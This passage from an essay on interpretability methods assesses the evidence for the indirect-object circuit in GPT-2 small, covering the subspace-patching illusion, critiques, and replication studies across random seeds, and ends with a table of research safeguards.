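Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened it. Anyone who ran only the first test would have concluded that the MLP carries the position signal.

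This can happen even in a small network with three hidden units. Suppose the network copies its input to the first and third units, keeps the second at zero, and outputs twice the second plus the third. Its output then equals its input, and the first unit has no effect on the output. A researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 3, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if the patch had replaced the input, although neither of the first two units normally passes the input on to the output. This happens because the patch uses the first unit's difference between the two runs to change the second unit, which affects the output but is normally always zero.

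Makelov and colleagues expect this illusion wherever an MLP that plays no part in a task sits between two components that pass information through the residual stream. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity can't affect its output. These dimensions can still differ between prompts, and a search can combine them with a normally inactive direction that does affect the output. The researchers found such a combination even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They also found the illusion in a larger GPT-2 model's recall of facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

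The researchers tested the direction on held-out sentences with new names, places, objects and templates, but this gave no protection. The useful checks were patching the whole component and removing the part of the direction that can't reach the output. The researchers recommend searching in the residual stream, because anything an earlier layer sends to a later one at the same word must pass through it.

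Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that sensible explanations can meet this definition of an illusion, and blame the practical examples on how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out, but think this unlikely because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP in such a position. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, a researcher who sees 46.7% for a direction and −8% for the whole component needs to explain the conflict before publishing.

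These results mostly support the original circuit. The residual-stream direction passed the checks that the MLP direction failed, and the S-inhibition heads write to the residual-stream direction, as Wang and colleagues' account predicts.

Lin and Liu cite the illusion as a consequence of unstated assumptions, and code the original paper as having no test that could have falsified its causal claim. That is somewhat harsh, since the researchers searched for knockouts that would break their circuit and reported finding some. They also found that knocking out the name movers activates normally quiet backup heads, which violates one of the assumptions that Lin and Liu want such papers to state. But the researchers never listed their assumptions, so readers have to work out what the backup heads imply for the rest of the claim.

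### Repeating the study in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the indirect-object task often, but few of the recent studies are independent replications. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reuses path patching and knockouts, so it shares many of the original analysis choices. An AI agent that rediscovers the circuit adds little evidence, because Haklay and colleagues found that language models had memorised much of it.

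Even the model's reported success rate differs between studies. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of that paper's prompts right, while Wang and colleagues originally reported 99.3%. The studies probably counted different things. Wang and colleagues required only that the model prefer "Mary" to "John", even if it gave some other word the highest probability.

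The most informative recent test is in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seed. The researchers tried all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, looking for the smallest set that carries the answer. A set carries the answer if copying its heads' activations from another prompt usually makes the model give that prompt's answer.

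GPT-2 small needed three heads, while each of the other five models needed only two. The researchers also checked every pair among all 144 heads and found that no pair was enough in GPT-2 small and exactly one was enough in each of the others. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, so the difference didn't show in their behaviour. With a stricter threshold, one model went from needing two heads to three and back to two in the second half of its training.

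He and colleagues found three heads, and Wang and colleagues found 26. These findings don't contradict each other, because He and colleagues asked which heads carry the answer, not how the model works it out. But their result limits Wang and colleagues' claim to one network. Another model that does the task equally well may not use the same number of heads, let alone the same ones.

A narrower version of the original claim fits all these results. When GPT-2 small chooses between two names in sentences of this kind, the 26 heads do much of the computation, mainly by making later heads attend less to the position of a repeated name.

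| Safeguard | When researchers applied it | What it showed | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the analysis choices | Later | Faithfulness can fall well below 87% or rise above 100% | The 87%, for one way of measuring |
| Registering predictions | Not reported for the original study; later teams tested roles that were already public | The choice of heads came from a search | The heads as a hypothesis for others to test |
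| Holding data back | Not for the original circuit; later for single directions | A misleading direction can pass on new names and templates | No independent support for the 87% |
| Writing new prompts | Originally, with random tokens and repeated names; later, on the circuit itself | Most of the tested roles hold up, but the model succeeds where the algorithm should fail | The heads, with extra connections, but not the exact algorithm |
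| Comparing with random circuits | Later | The circuit beats random ones with 90% of the model's connections, but about 20% of its own are dispensable | A circuit far better than chance, but not the smallest possible |
| Trying the tests on known circuits | Later | Compiled circuits pass all three strict tests, and this one fails all three | An approximate account |
| Looking for rival mechanisms | Partly originally, through knockouts; later, through single directions | Backup heads take over, and parts outside the circuit matter | The position signal, but not the claim to completeness |
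| Testing retrained networks | Later | Equally accurate models need different numbers of heads to carry the answer | A claim about GPT-2 small only |
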